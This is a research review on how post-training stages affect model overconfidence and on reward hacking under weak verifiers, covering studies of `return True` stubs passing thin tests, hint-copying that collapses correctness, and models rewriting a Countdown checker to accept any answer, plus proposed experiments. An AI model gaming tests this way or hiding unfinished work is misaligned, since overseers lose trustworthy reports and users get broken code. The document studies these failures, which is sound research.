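In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured token probability in answers to 22,267 trivia and encyclopedia questions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. They also followed confident errors through every published stage of Tülu 3. They did not test code or disclosure.

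The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the tuned models made between 560 and 2,061. The increase ranged from 10 times for Mistral-Nemo-12B to 35 times for Qwen3-8B. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real factual mistakes, so faulty scoring doesn't explain the increase.

The tuned models were also confident more often when they were right. For Mistral-7B, confident correct answers rose from 2,378 in the base model to 4,133 in the tuned one, while confident errors rose from 97 to 1,366. The share of confident answers that were wrong therefore rose from 4% to 25%. This is a serious loss of reliability, though smaller than the 14-fold rise in confident errors suggests.

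To see whether the chat template was responsible, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models plain question-and-answer prompts. The introduction to their paper says that confident errors were still 4.1 to 6.0 times as common as in the base models. Their table shows a range of 4.1 to 13.7, because the introduction leaves out Mistral-7B:

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, plain prompt | Increase with plain prompt |
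|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7× |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0× |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1× |

Removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase in overconfidence in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. Some increase remained in all three, so the weights clearly matter, but the template mattered more in Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

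The plain prompts weren't identical either, although the paper says they were. According to its appendix, the base models received an instruction and two worked examples, while the tuned models received only the question. The counts also vary between tables for the same model and questions. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison and from 92 to 924 in the template test. The effect goes in the same direction throughout, but the exact multiples are not very reliable.

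The Tülu 3 results come from four published checkpoints and are more useful for comparing training stages. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the reported rates of confident right and wrong answers.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all confident answers | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% | 2.82 |
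| DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13% | 1.94 |

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, so the falling values in the last column show the model becoming surer of how each answer begins. SFT multiplied confident errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. DPO added the largest number, 363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR. Preference tuning is therefore one of three contributors, but someone who compared only the base and final models could easily blame it for the whole increase.

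Answers stayed at about three tokens throughout the Tülu 3 lineage, so length can't explain the trend. Length did distort the results in a lineage based on Mistral-7B, where confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model had begun to answer in sentences, and uncertainty about ordinary words such as "official" pulled its average probability below the 0.95 threshold. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341. First-token entropy doesn't fully solve this problem, because the first token of a sentence may be "The", which a model can predict confidently even when it is unsure of the fact.

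Huang and colleagues think the cause is that the DPO loss never reaches zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude βσ(−βΔ). With β at 0.1, this falls from 0.05 at the start of training to 0.027 when Δ is 10 and 0.0007 when Δ is 50. They argue that if the model doesn't know the relevant fact, DPO will keep increasing Δ by making the model surer of its top choice. The formula does imply that training keeps pushing Δ up, but the model doesn't have to become surer of its top choice, since Δ can also grow by making the rejected answer less likely.

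They tested the idea by capping how far Δ could reduce the loss, with a lower cap for requests where the starting model was uncertain. After one pass through the preference data, Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,591 with the cap, only 2.4% fewer. After eight passes, the counts were 2,409 and 1,559. Since the two versions differed only in the loss, this is good evidence that prolonged DPO can cause confident errors, but it is much weaker evidence about a normal run with one pass through the data.

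### Different objectives on the same questions

The stages of Tülu 3 differ in both data and objective. Xie, Liu and Yao (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the objective by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same 35,000 examples. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other options. For maths and trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

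| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| RL | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues attribute SFT's advantage to its objective. SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, which produces calibrated probabilities if the data represent the task well. RL and DPO increase the probability of whatever earns a reward or wins a comparison, with no target for how high it should go.

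The paper concludes that RL and DPO damage calibration, but expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, fell in both of those runs too. The paper attributes this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence stays the same. That can't be the whole explanation, because on trivia without supporting documents, DPO lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.172 although accuracy also fell slightly. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is better evidence against DPO, the only method that lowered it. It fell most on school maths problems, from 0.773 to 0.629.

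The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can show whether more SFT repairs overconfidence but not whether DPO would cause it in a model that had only been through SFT. The DPO pairs were also unusual in that the rejected answers were random wrong labels on multiple-choice and self-assessment questions, and empty strings on maths and trivia. No pair came from a judge favouring a polished answer over an honest one. If anything, the empty strings taught the model to prefer a correct answer to no answer, but not what to do when it has no correct answer.

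SFT gave the best results in Xie and colleagues' study, but it quadrupled confident errors in Tülu 3. The two results are compatible because the training examples were very different. Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of task they tested, using both right and wrong answers, each with a correct "Yes" or "No" verdict. Tülu 3's SFT trained a base model on a broad mixture of examples. A model learns about confidence from its SFT examples, and it may learn very little if they contain only finished answers.

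Measuring confidence at a different point can also reverse the ranking. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of maths problems by SFT, by RL, and by on-policy distillation, in which a larger model gives the student feedback on each token of the student's own attempts. They did not include DPO. They measured confidence before, during and after the reasoning, by how strongly the model's probabilities concentrated on a few next tokens.

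Before any reasoning, the RL model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Its confidence predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.32, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The AUROC was 0.53 for the SFT model and 0.64 for the distilled model. After the reasoning, Li and colleagues took a majority vote among the most confident tenth of each model's answers. Using only these answers instead of all of them raised the RL model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%.

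Xie and colleagues also measured confidence after the model had answered, and SFT did far better than RL on that measure. The type of SFT may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues trained their model to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and its right and wrong attempts ended up with similar confidence. For maths and trivia, Xie and colleagues trained the model on correct answers it had written itself, plus the explicit verdicts. The measures also differ, because a model can write each step with high confidence and still answer "No" when asked whether the result is right.

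In both the Tülu 3 lineage and the Qwen3-4B experiment, confidence predicted correctness less well after DPO. A judge's preference for polished responses cannot explain the change in either case. Neither experiment measured whether the model warned users.

### Tracing a change back to the preference data

If warnings became rarer at DPO, the next step would be to find which pairs were responsible. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for a different behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It did so in about 7% of responses, compared with almost none before DPO.

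OLMo 2's DPO data contains 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, the developers collected responses from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and another response, picked at random, became the rejected one. Some pairs had reversed labels, so the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

To find the pairs that mattered, Xiao and Aranguri fed the SFT checkpoint two responses to the same prompt, its own and the DPO checkpoint's. They averaged the model's internal activations over each response and subtracted the SFT average from the DPO average to get a vector representing the change in behaviour. They then averaged these vectors over 150 prompts where the problem appeared.

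Each preference pair also has a vector, calculated by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the preferred response's. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way. A high-ranking pair should push the model towards the new behaviour. Ranking the whole dataset took 12 hours on one high-end GPU and cost about $30.

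Similarity alone doesn't show that a pair caused the behaviour, so the researchers changed 30,000 of the pairs, only 8% of the data, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses to 2.9%, and swapping their preferred and rejected labels reduced them to 1.7%. Since the starting checkpoint was the same, this is strong evidence that these pairs helped cause the behaviour. The remaining harmful responses may have come from pairs further down the ranking.

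The same method could find which preference pairs make a model stop warning users about unfinished code. A researcher would collect impossible coding tasks on which the SFT checkpoint warns the user and the DPO checkpoint doesn't, compute a vector from the difference between the two responses, and look for preference pairs that point in the same direction. The responses would probably also differ in length and tone, so this vector might find pairs that favour short answers instead. Comparing answers that contain the same unfinished code with and without a warning would give a cleaner vector. The researcher should also remove 30,000 random pairs in a separate run, to see how much of any improvement comes from having less preference data.

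The search might find no pairs that stand out. If GPT-4o slightly preferred tidy answers, that preference could have had a small effect on many pairs, and removing the top 8% would then do less than it did for harmful requests. That result would still suggest changing the grading rubric.

### Training on the same pairs with different labels

A controlled test can show directly whether preferences over warnings change disclosure. For each of, say, 10,000 coding requests, a researcher would write a disclosed and a concealed version of the same stub, as in the fine-tuning experiment. The researcher would then add these pairs to OLMo 2's ordinary preference data and run DPO three times from the same SFT checkpoint:

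- Disclosure: the answer with the warning is always the preferred one.
- Polish: the answer without the warning is always the preferred one.
- Neutral: a coin toss decides each label, so the pushes for and against warnings roughly cancel.

All three runs would use the same requests and answers and differ only in their labels. If the model from the polish run concealed more failures on impossible tasks than the model from the neutral run, the labels would be the cause. A fourth run on the ordinary data alone would show how much OLMo 2's existing pairs affect disclosure. Each run needs at least three repetitions because Kou and colleagues found that a single DPO run can give an unusually large effect.

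As with fine-tuning, the researcher should check each model for needless stubs and false warnings on tasks it can finish. To discourage false warnings, the researcher could add pairs of finished programs in which only the rejected one has a false warning, and include these pairs in every run to keep the comparison fair.

A clear difference between the disclosure and polish runs would prove only that preference tuning can change disclosure. Whether it does in practice depends on what real judges prefer, which a further run could test. GPT-4o would grade the 10,000 pairs with the rubric that OLMo 2's developers used, and DPO would train on its labels. If GPT-4o chose the polished answer in 80% of pairs, the resulting model should conceal unfinished code nearly as much as the model from the polish run. The researcher could also check whether giving GPT-4o test results changes its labels. The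 labels might not improve, because weak tests can pass `return True` and fail an honest stub that raises an error.

The number of pairs also matters, so the researcher should repeat the test with 100 and 1,000 added pairs and count the pairs in the real data that differ mainly in a warning. Even if those pairs are too few to matter, broader preferences for short or confident answers could have the same effect.

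Constructed pairs may also teach a cruder habit than real ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations to spot bad programs. It did little better than chance on their own model, although a similar detector had scored an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A final version of the test should therefore leave out the constructed answers and swap the labels on pairs already in OLMo 2's data whose answers differ in disclosure.

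## Do weak tests in reinforcement learning create concealed failure or select it?

RLVR rewards only what the model itself writes, whereas DPO can train on other models' answers. The effect of weak tests therefore depends partly on how often the model wrote concealed stubs before RLVR.

### How a passing stub earns credit

Most open reasoning models go through this stage with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It calculates advantages as in the OLMo 3 example earlier, but also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For attempt *i* with reward *rᵢ*:

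*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes one variant that leaves out the division and another that skips any group whose attempts all earn the same reward.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task. Two are stubs that pass a weak test suite, and the other six fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so each stub gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Full tests would give all eight attempts a reward of zero, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

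If the model sometimes solves the task, thin tests give the stubs the same credit as the real solutions:

| Group of eight | Tests | Correct | Stub | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stubs, 6 other failures | Thin | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 stubs, 6 other failures | Full | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 correct, 2 stubs, 4 other failures | Thin | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 correct, 2 stubs, 4 other failures | Full | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

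Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives rare successes more credit. If one stub passes and the other seven attempts in its group fail, the stub gets an advantage of +2.65. But training can reward a stub only if the model writes one. If the model writes stubs in 1% of its attempts, about 7.7% of groups contain at least one, compared with only about one group in 12,500 if it writes them in one of every 100,000 attempts.

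Weak tests could still create concealed failure, because each update changes the model that writes the next attempts. They might first reward programs that skip a few checks, then programs that skip more, until the model writes stubs it would almost never have written at the start.

The advantage also ignores comments. A `return True` gets the same reward whether or not the model adds a comment that the checksum is missing, so weak tests don't directly reward hiding the gap. But they do penalize disclosing it by raising an error, because a stub that raises an error fails. Suppose that, of 100 unfinished answers, 40 raise an error, 30 return a constant with a warning comment, and 30 return a constant with no warning. The concealment rate is 30%. If training removes the 40 that raise an error and keeps the other two groups in equal proportion, the rate rises to 50%, even though the reward never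 favoured leaving out the comment.

### How often real test suites accept wrong code

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested whether a Claude model could write patches that passed a task's test suite without solving the problem. The model saw the bug report, the tests and the start of the correct fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on extra inputs to see whether they behaved the same way. On 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs.

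An acceptance rate of this kind therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A patch can also behave differently without being wrong. For Sonnet 5.5, the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks. When Rajan withheld the correct fix from the prompt, 31% of the patches that passed were the correct fix.

Attacks show what a model could get past the tests if it tried. To see what tests had let through in practice, Rajan examined the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task), each kept because its final patch passed the tests. Rajan set aside the patches that matched the correct fix (about 7% of those extracted) and ran 873 of the others, one per task. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the correct fix on a case that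 the bug report described.

That 19.4% is an upper limit on the share of wrong patches. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches and judged 60 wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless ones differed in things like formatting or the order of results. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong, so the share of wrong patches ranges from 6.4%, counting those both models judged wrong, to 10.5%, counting those at least one did. No person labeled any of the cases. In the training data of another agent, R2EGym-32B, the same procedure found a different result in 16.7% of the patches and a wrong fix in 5.4%.

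Some of the wrong patches look like unfinished code presented as finished. One was supposed to load 589 lexers (components that split source code into tokens) but loaded only 400. Another made an exception for the exact path the test checked. But Rajan compared only the patches, not what the agents wrote about them, so these are rates of accepted wrong code, not concealment.

Weak tests could have had an effect here before any reinforcement learning, as with OLMo 3's SFT filters. Rajan does not say what the wrong patches did to the model.

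### Training on original and extra tests

To find out what leaky tests do during training, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of the same model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP+, an expanded edition with about 105 more per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps with GRPO groups of eight, and everything else, including the random seeds, was the same.

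The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhang also used the extra tests to score every model on 292 tasks not used in training, 128 from MBPP and 164 from an expanded version of HumanEval.

Zhang preregistered the main questions, writing down the analyses and success criteria before collecting the data. Results on those questions are confirmatory. The others are exploratory and deserve less weight, because a researcher who has seen the data can choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that gives the most striking result.

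In the main confirmatory comparison, the leaky tests did little measurable harm to the model's skill. After 400 steps, Qwen trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on the unseen tasks than Qwen trained on the leaky tests (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The one-sided 95% upper bound was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

However, the models had gained little skill that they could lose. Training raised Qwen's scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, so the effect could still be large relative to the gain even though the result rules out a large absolute effect.

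Qwen's training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests than with the extra ones. Judged by the reward graph alone, Qwen would have seemed much better at programming after training with the leaky tests.

The table gives Zhang's other main results. A false positive here is a program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. A task counts as leaky if, before training, the model produced at least one false positive in 16 attempts at it.

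| Result | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a task's leakiness before training and its false positives during it | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False positives among rewarded programs, leaky tasks minus others | Confirmatory | +43.8 points | +45.6 | +34.4 |
| False positives that were truly wrong | Exploratory | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
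| Groups with a passing program where every pass was a false positive | Exploratory | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

The share of false positives that are truly wrong is well below 100% because some of the extra tests reject correct code, for instance by using inputs that the task never allowed. Zhang classified all 2,821 of Qwen's false positives under written rules and found that 1,342 were truly wrong. The share fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang added rules for faulty tests. The 95% interval for the final share is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the false positives came from the same few tasks. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

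The last row of the table corresponds to the group with two stubs and six failures. In roughly one in eight groups with at least one passing program, only programs that the extra tests rejected received positive advantage.

### Did the wrong programs become more common?

If training had taught Qwen to exploit the leaky tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of its rewarded programs. Their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within chance. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. These comparisons were only exploratory evidence about the mechanism, so Zhang preregistered a confirmatory follow-up with new 800-step runs of DeepSeek and Llama. Neither model met the criterion for growth, although the follow-up would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points in Llama.

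Zhang also looked for the same errors in the models before reinforcement learning. Eleven kinds of wrong output had recurred during training. Zhang sampled new programs from the starting models and kept only those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Nine of the eleven kinds were at least as common among these programs as among the false positives from training, or seven if the three models are combined differently. This comparison is exploratory, but it is fairly direct evidence that the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the models already made.

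Zhang calls this selection because the tests reward existing errors. In a stricter sense, selection means making a behaviour more frequent, which would require the share of false positives to rise. The experiment found no clear selection in that sense, and no creation.

The training may have been too brief to show either. The 2,821 false positives were 8.82% of Qwen's attempts on the leaky tests, which implies about 32,000 attempts over five runs, or two groups of eight attempts per step. Each 400-step run therefore returned to each of the 250 tasks only about three times, and each 800-step run about six. That gave the model few chances to learn a mistake that is rewarded on only one task. It would have had far more chances to learn a trick that works on many tasks, but Zhang searched the false positives and found no signs of one. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 wrong programs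 were different.

Most of these programs also read like honest attempts with a bug. They are closer to an IBAN function that mishandles spaces than to `return True`. Zhang did not count stubs or disclosures. The experiment shows that a leaky test suite can reward ordinary wrong code for several hundred steps without making it more common. It is much weaker evidence about a stub that the model could use repeatedly.

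### A run in which correctness collapsed

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, tested a trick of that kind on a task that didn't involve programming. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a small table of rules, which gave a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one error in the first ten, so copying the hint earned the reward for a wrong answer every time.

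The researchers used SFT to teach Qwen2 0.5B both to solve the task and to copy the hint. In the last round of SFT, 30% of the examples were correct solutions, 30% copied the hint, and 40% were answers the verifier would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with 16 responses in each.

| Measured on test prompts | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
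| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong, of all accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs showed the same three changes after only 320 training responses each. Moya and colleagues also ran versions from the same SFT checkpoint that corrected the updates using truthful labels for some of the accepted responses. Labeling a quarter of the accepted responses was enough to reach 95.2% correctness. The model could therefore learn the task, and the collapse came from the reward for copying.

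This is selection in the full sense, because reinforcement learning made a behaviour that SFT had planted almost universal. It isn't evidence that weak tests can create a behaviour. (Reinforcement learning after SFT on examples of cheating raises further questions about how two stages combine.)

Moya and colleagues also worked out when accepted errors grow. Let *q* be their share of all accepted responses. Let *g*, *w* and *n* be the average directions in which the model's weights would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. In an idealized version of training, with exact updates and a verifier that accepts every correct response, *q* grows exactly when:

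(*w* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q*‖*w* − *g*‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it is larger when accepted errors are already common. The first term depends on what else the model learns, and it is negative when moving from rejected answers towards correct ones also moves the model away from the accepted errors. Suppose the first term is −0.2 and ‖*w* − *g*‖² is 1. Accepted errors become more common only if they already make up more than 20% of accepted responses. Below that share, training with the faulty verifier makes them rarer.

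In simulations with a much simpler model, the trend in correctness depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, it rose for a while and then fell, and at 10% it rose for the whole recorded period.

They also proved that the training record alone cannot reveal the problem. Two tasks can have the same verifier and produce the same rewards, even though every accepted answer is right in one task and many are wrong in the other. Researchers therefore need a separate check on correctness, such as hidden tests that are not used to calculate the reward.

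### Why one verifier did so much more damage

| | Leaky suite | Digit task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of accepted responses early on | About 15% by the extra tests, perhaps half of that in truth | 56% |
| Kind of error | Many mistakes, each tied to a task | One trick that works on every prompt |
| Origin of the error | The starting model's own mistakes | Examples added in SFT |
| Model size | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 0.5 billion |
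| Training attempts per run | About 6,400 | 320 |

The smaller model was trained far less and damaged far more, so neither scale nor training length can explain the collapse. The starting share and the kind of error are better candidates, but the two experiments differ in both, so they alone can't separate their effects.

Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Much of the theory treats a verifier's mistakes as random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), for example, models them as flips of the true label, with one rate for accepting wrong answers and another for rejecting right ones. Researchers often combine the two rates into one number:

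*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the theory, learning slows as *J* falls towards 0, stops at 0, and goes in the wrong direction when *J* is negative. Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered the final score on a maths benchmark only from 75.85% to 72.02%.

But *J* doesn't show whether a verifier's mistakes are random or ones a model can exploit repeatedly. Suppose one verifier accepts 15% of wrong programs at random, and another accepts exactly those wrong programs that contain only `return True`, which also make up 15%. If both accept all correct programs, *J* is 0.85 for each, but only the second rewards the same wrong program every time.

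Egashira and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi review, tested repeatable verifier errors on arithmetic problems. They made the verifier accept any answer that contained a certain word, even if it was wrong. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When the word was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a word that worked only half the time.

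The size of the damage followed the extra reward an answer earned by using the word, multiplied by how often the model used the word at the start of training. Researchers can measure both factors before training, so this product is more useful than calling an error "exploitable" after a model has exploited it.

The same product suggests that thin tests would encourage stubs mainly on hard tasks. Suppose a stub that returns a constant passes thin tests 30% of the time. Its pass rate is 25 points higher than that of the model's other attempts on hard tasks, where those pass 5% of the time, but 50 points lower on easy tasks, where they pass 80% of the time. A model trained on a mixture could learn to finish easy functions and fake hard ones, and its overall stub rate might barely change.

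Chance matters too, at least for errors that a model has to discover. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a second model judged the trained model's answers to maths problems. In five of ten otherwise identical runs, the trained model collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted. A researcher who did only one or two runs could easily have seen no effect.

Training length may help explain why Zhang found so little, though it can't explain the digit task. In work by Helff and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples, but the checker tested only whether their answers gave the right labels. Some models learned to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, much as a program can return exactly the values the tests check for. The reward and the true score began to diverge only after about 250 steps.

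Evidence also suggests that better tests help larger models. *CodeContests+* (2025) compares two sets of tests for the same programming-contest problems by training Qwen2.5-32B on each. With the improved tests, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 0.786 to 0.812 on medium problems and from 0.329 to 0.340 on hard ones. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which describes another way of generating tests, reports that test quality matters a great deal for reinforcement learning.

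The gain in *CodeContests+* may come from accepting more correct programs rather than catching more wrong ones, though. In the older data, the tests for more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems rejected nearly every correct submission. A model can't learn much from a problem if correct solutions are almost never rewarded, so repairing these tests could have produced the gain on its own.

### Three strengths of verifier

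A cleaner experiment would weaken one test suite in steps and keep everything else fixed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) is a small precedent, in which 100 wrong programs went through successively stricter checkers. A checker that accepted printed text as proof of a right answer passed 55 of them. Requiring the function to return the answer cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to none. Ray then used simple search procedures, rather than a language model, to choose among fixed templates, and they settled on wrong programs that passed the weak checkers.

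For confident incompleteness, three verifiers would cover the useful range: full hidden tests, thin tests, and a check that calls the function once and accepts anything that doesn't crash or hang. Here are the rewards they would give to six answers to the IBAN request, if the thin tests contain only valid numbers:

| Answer | Full tests | Thin tests | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete function | 1 | 1 | 1 |
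| Checks only the length | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `return True`, no warning | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `return True` with a TODO comment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns an empty string | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Raises `NotImplementedError` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thin tests should be a subset of the full ones, so that every program a stricter verifier accepts also passes the weaker ones. The verifiers would then differ only in their false positives. The tests were not nested this way in Zhang's experiment, where the original and extra tests mostly had no inputs in common, or in *CodeContests+*.

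Every run would start from the same checkpoint and use the same problems and number of attempts, with several random seeds. The OLMo 3 base model would be a natural choice because RL-Zero-Code already applies reinforcement learning to it directly. Each problem should come up dozens of times, or at least far more than three.

The weakest verifier, which checks only that code runs, might not produce the most stubs. If seven of eight attempts run and one raises `NotImplementedError`, the stub that raises the error gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, whether they are complete or not. This strongly discourages stubs that raise errors, but it favours concealed stubs over serious attempts only where serious attempts often crash. Thin tests can favour concealed stubs more than this verifier does on hard problems, where `return True` may be one of the few answers that pass.

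A variant of the weakest check would load the file without calling the function, so a stub that raises an error would also pass. If the model stopped raising errors to disclose unfinished code under the check that calls the function, but kept doing so under the check that only loads the file, the penalty for crashing would be the cause.

The experiment also needs a control for random error, in which the verifier uses the full tests but accepts wrong programs at random, as often as the thin tests do. If stubs became common with the thin tests but not with this control, the cause would be that stubs reliably pass the thin tests, not just that the verifier makes many mistakes. Researchers should also record how many groups had any difference in reward, since a verifier that passes or fails nearly everything gives the model little to learn from.

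At regular points in training, each model would attempt ordinary and impossible tasks, as in the fine-tuning experiment. Both kinds of task are necessary because weak tests could increase the number of stubs without changing the share that carry a warning comment.

Determining whether reinforcement learning created stubs or selected ones the model could already write requires many samples from the starting checkpoint. If none of *n* samples contains a stub, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. With 10,000 samples, the rate could therefore still be 0.03%, enough to produce about 30 stubs in 100,000 training attempts, which weak tests could then reward. Researchers who want to claim creation should therefore draw several times as many samples from the starting model, on the same problems, as the trained model wrote before stubs became common.

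Even then, the starting model assigns every possible program some probability, so saying that training created the behaviour can only mean that it was previously too rare for training to be likely to sample it. If sampling from the starting model finds no examples, calculating the probability it assigns to prewritten stubs, as Kou and colleagues did with replies in different dialects, would still give an estimate of how rare the behaviour is.

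A final run could use the thin tests but give zero reward to any program that the stub detector flags. If concealed stubs stayed rare, that would mean the reward for stubs made them common in the ordinary thin-test run. If they became common anyway, the model would have to be either learning them from other rewarded programs, such as ones that skip half of the checks, or writing stubs that the detector misses.

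## Can one stage plant a behaviour that only a later stage brings out?

Weak tests can reward stubs only if the model writes them, so a slight habit of writing stubs, learned in an earlier stage, could determine what reinforcement learning does later, even if it is too rare for researchers to notice in the earlier checkpoint.

### Cheating at Countdown

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task on which cheating can be measured exactly. The task uses the number game Countdown, in which the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each once. The model receives two Python files. One holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and the other holds the function that checks the answer. The model has to return both files, so instead of solving the puzzle it can swap it for an easier one or rewrite the checker to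 accept any answer.

Each attempt receives a proxy reward and a true reward. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checker accepts the returned answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, which a short program can verify. A model cheats when it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. The researchers trained with the proxy reward plus a reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for evaluation.

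For the SFT examples, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, with summaries of its reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. Developers often filter examples this way, but the filter can't remove cheating that earns the reward. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, or roughly 190, contained cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes rewrote the checker when it couldn't find a solution.

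Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning alone to eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. They then gave those six SFT on o4-mini's examples before the same reinforcement learning. After SFT, the models still almost never cheated, but most of them learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at cheating on 80–90% of puzzles, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

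The smaller models look more resistant, but the researchers also trained them differently. They updated all the weights of the 3B and 4B models, but for the larger models they trained only small matrices added to the original weights.

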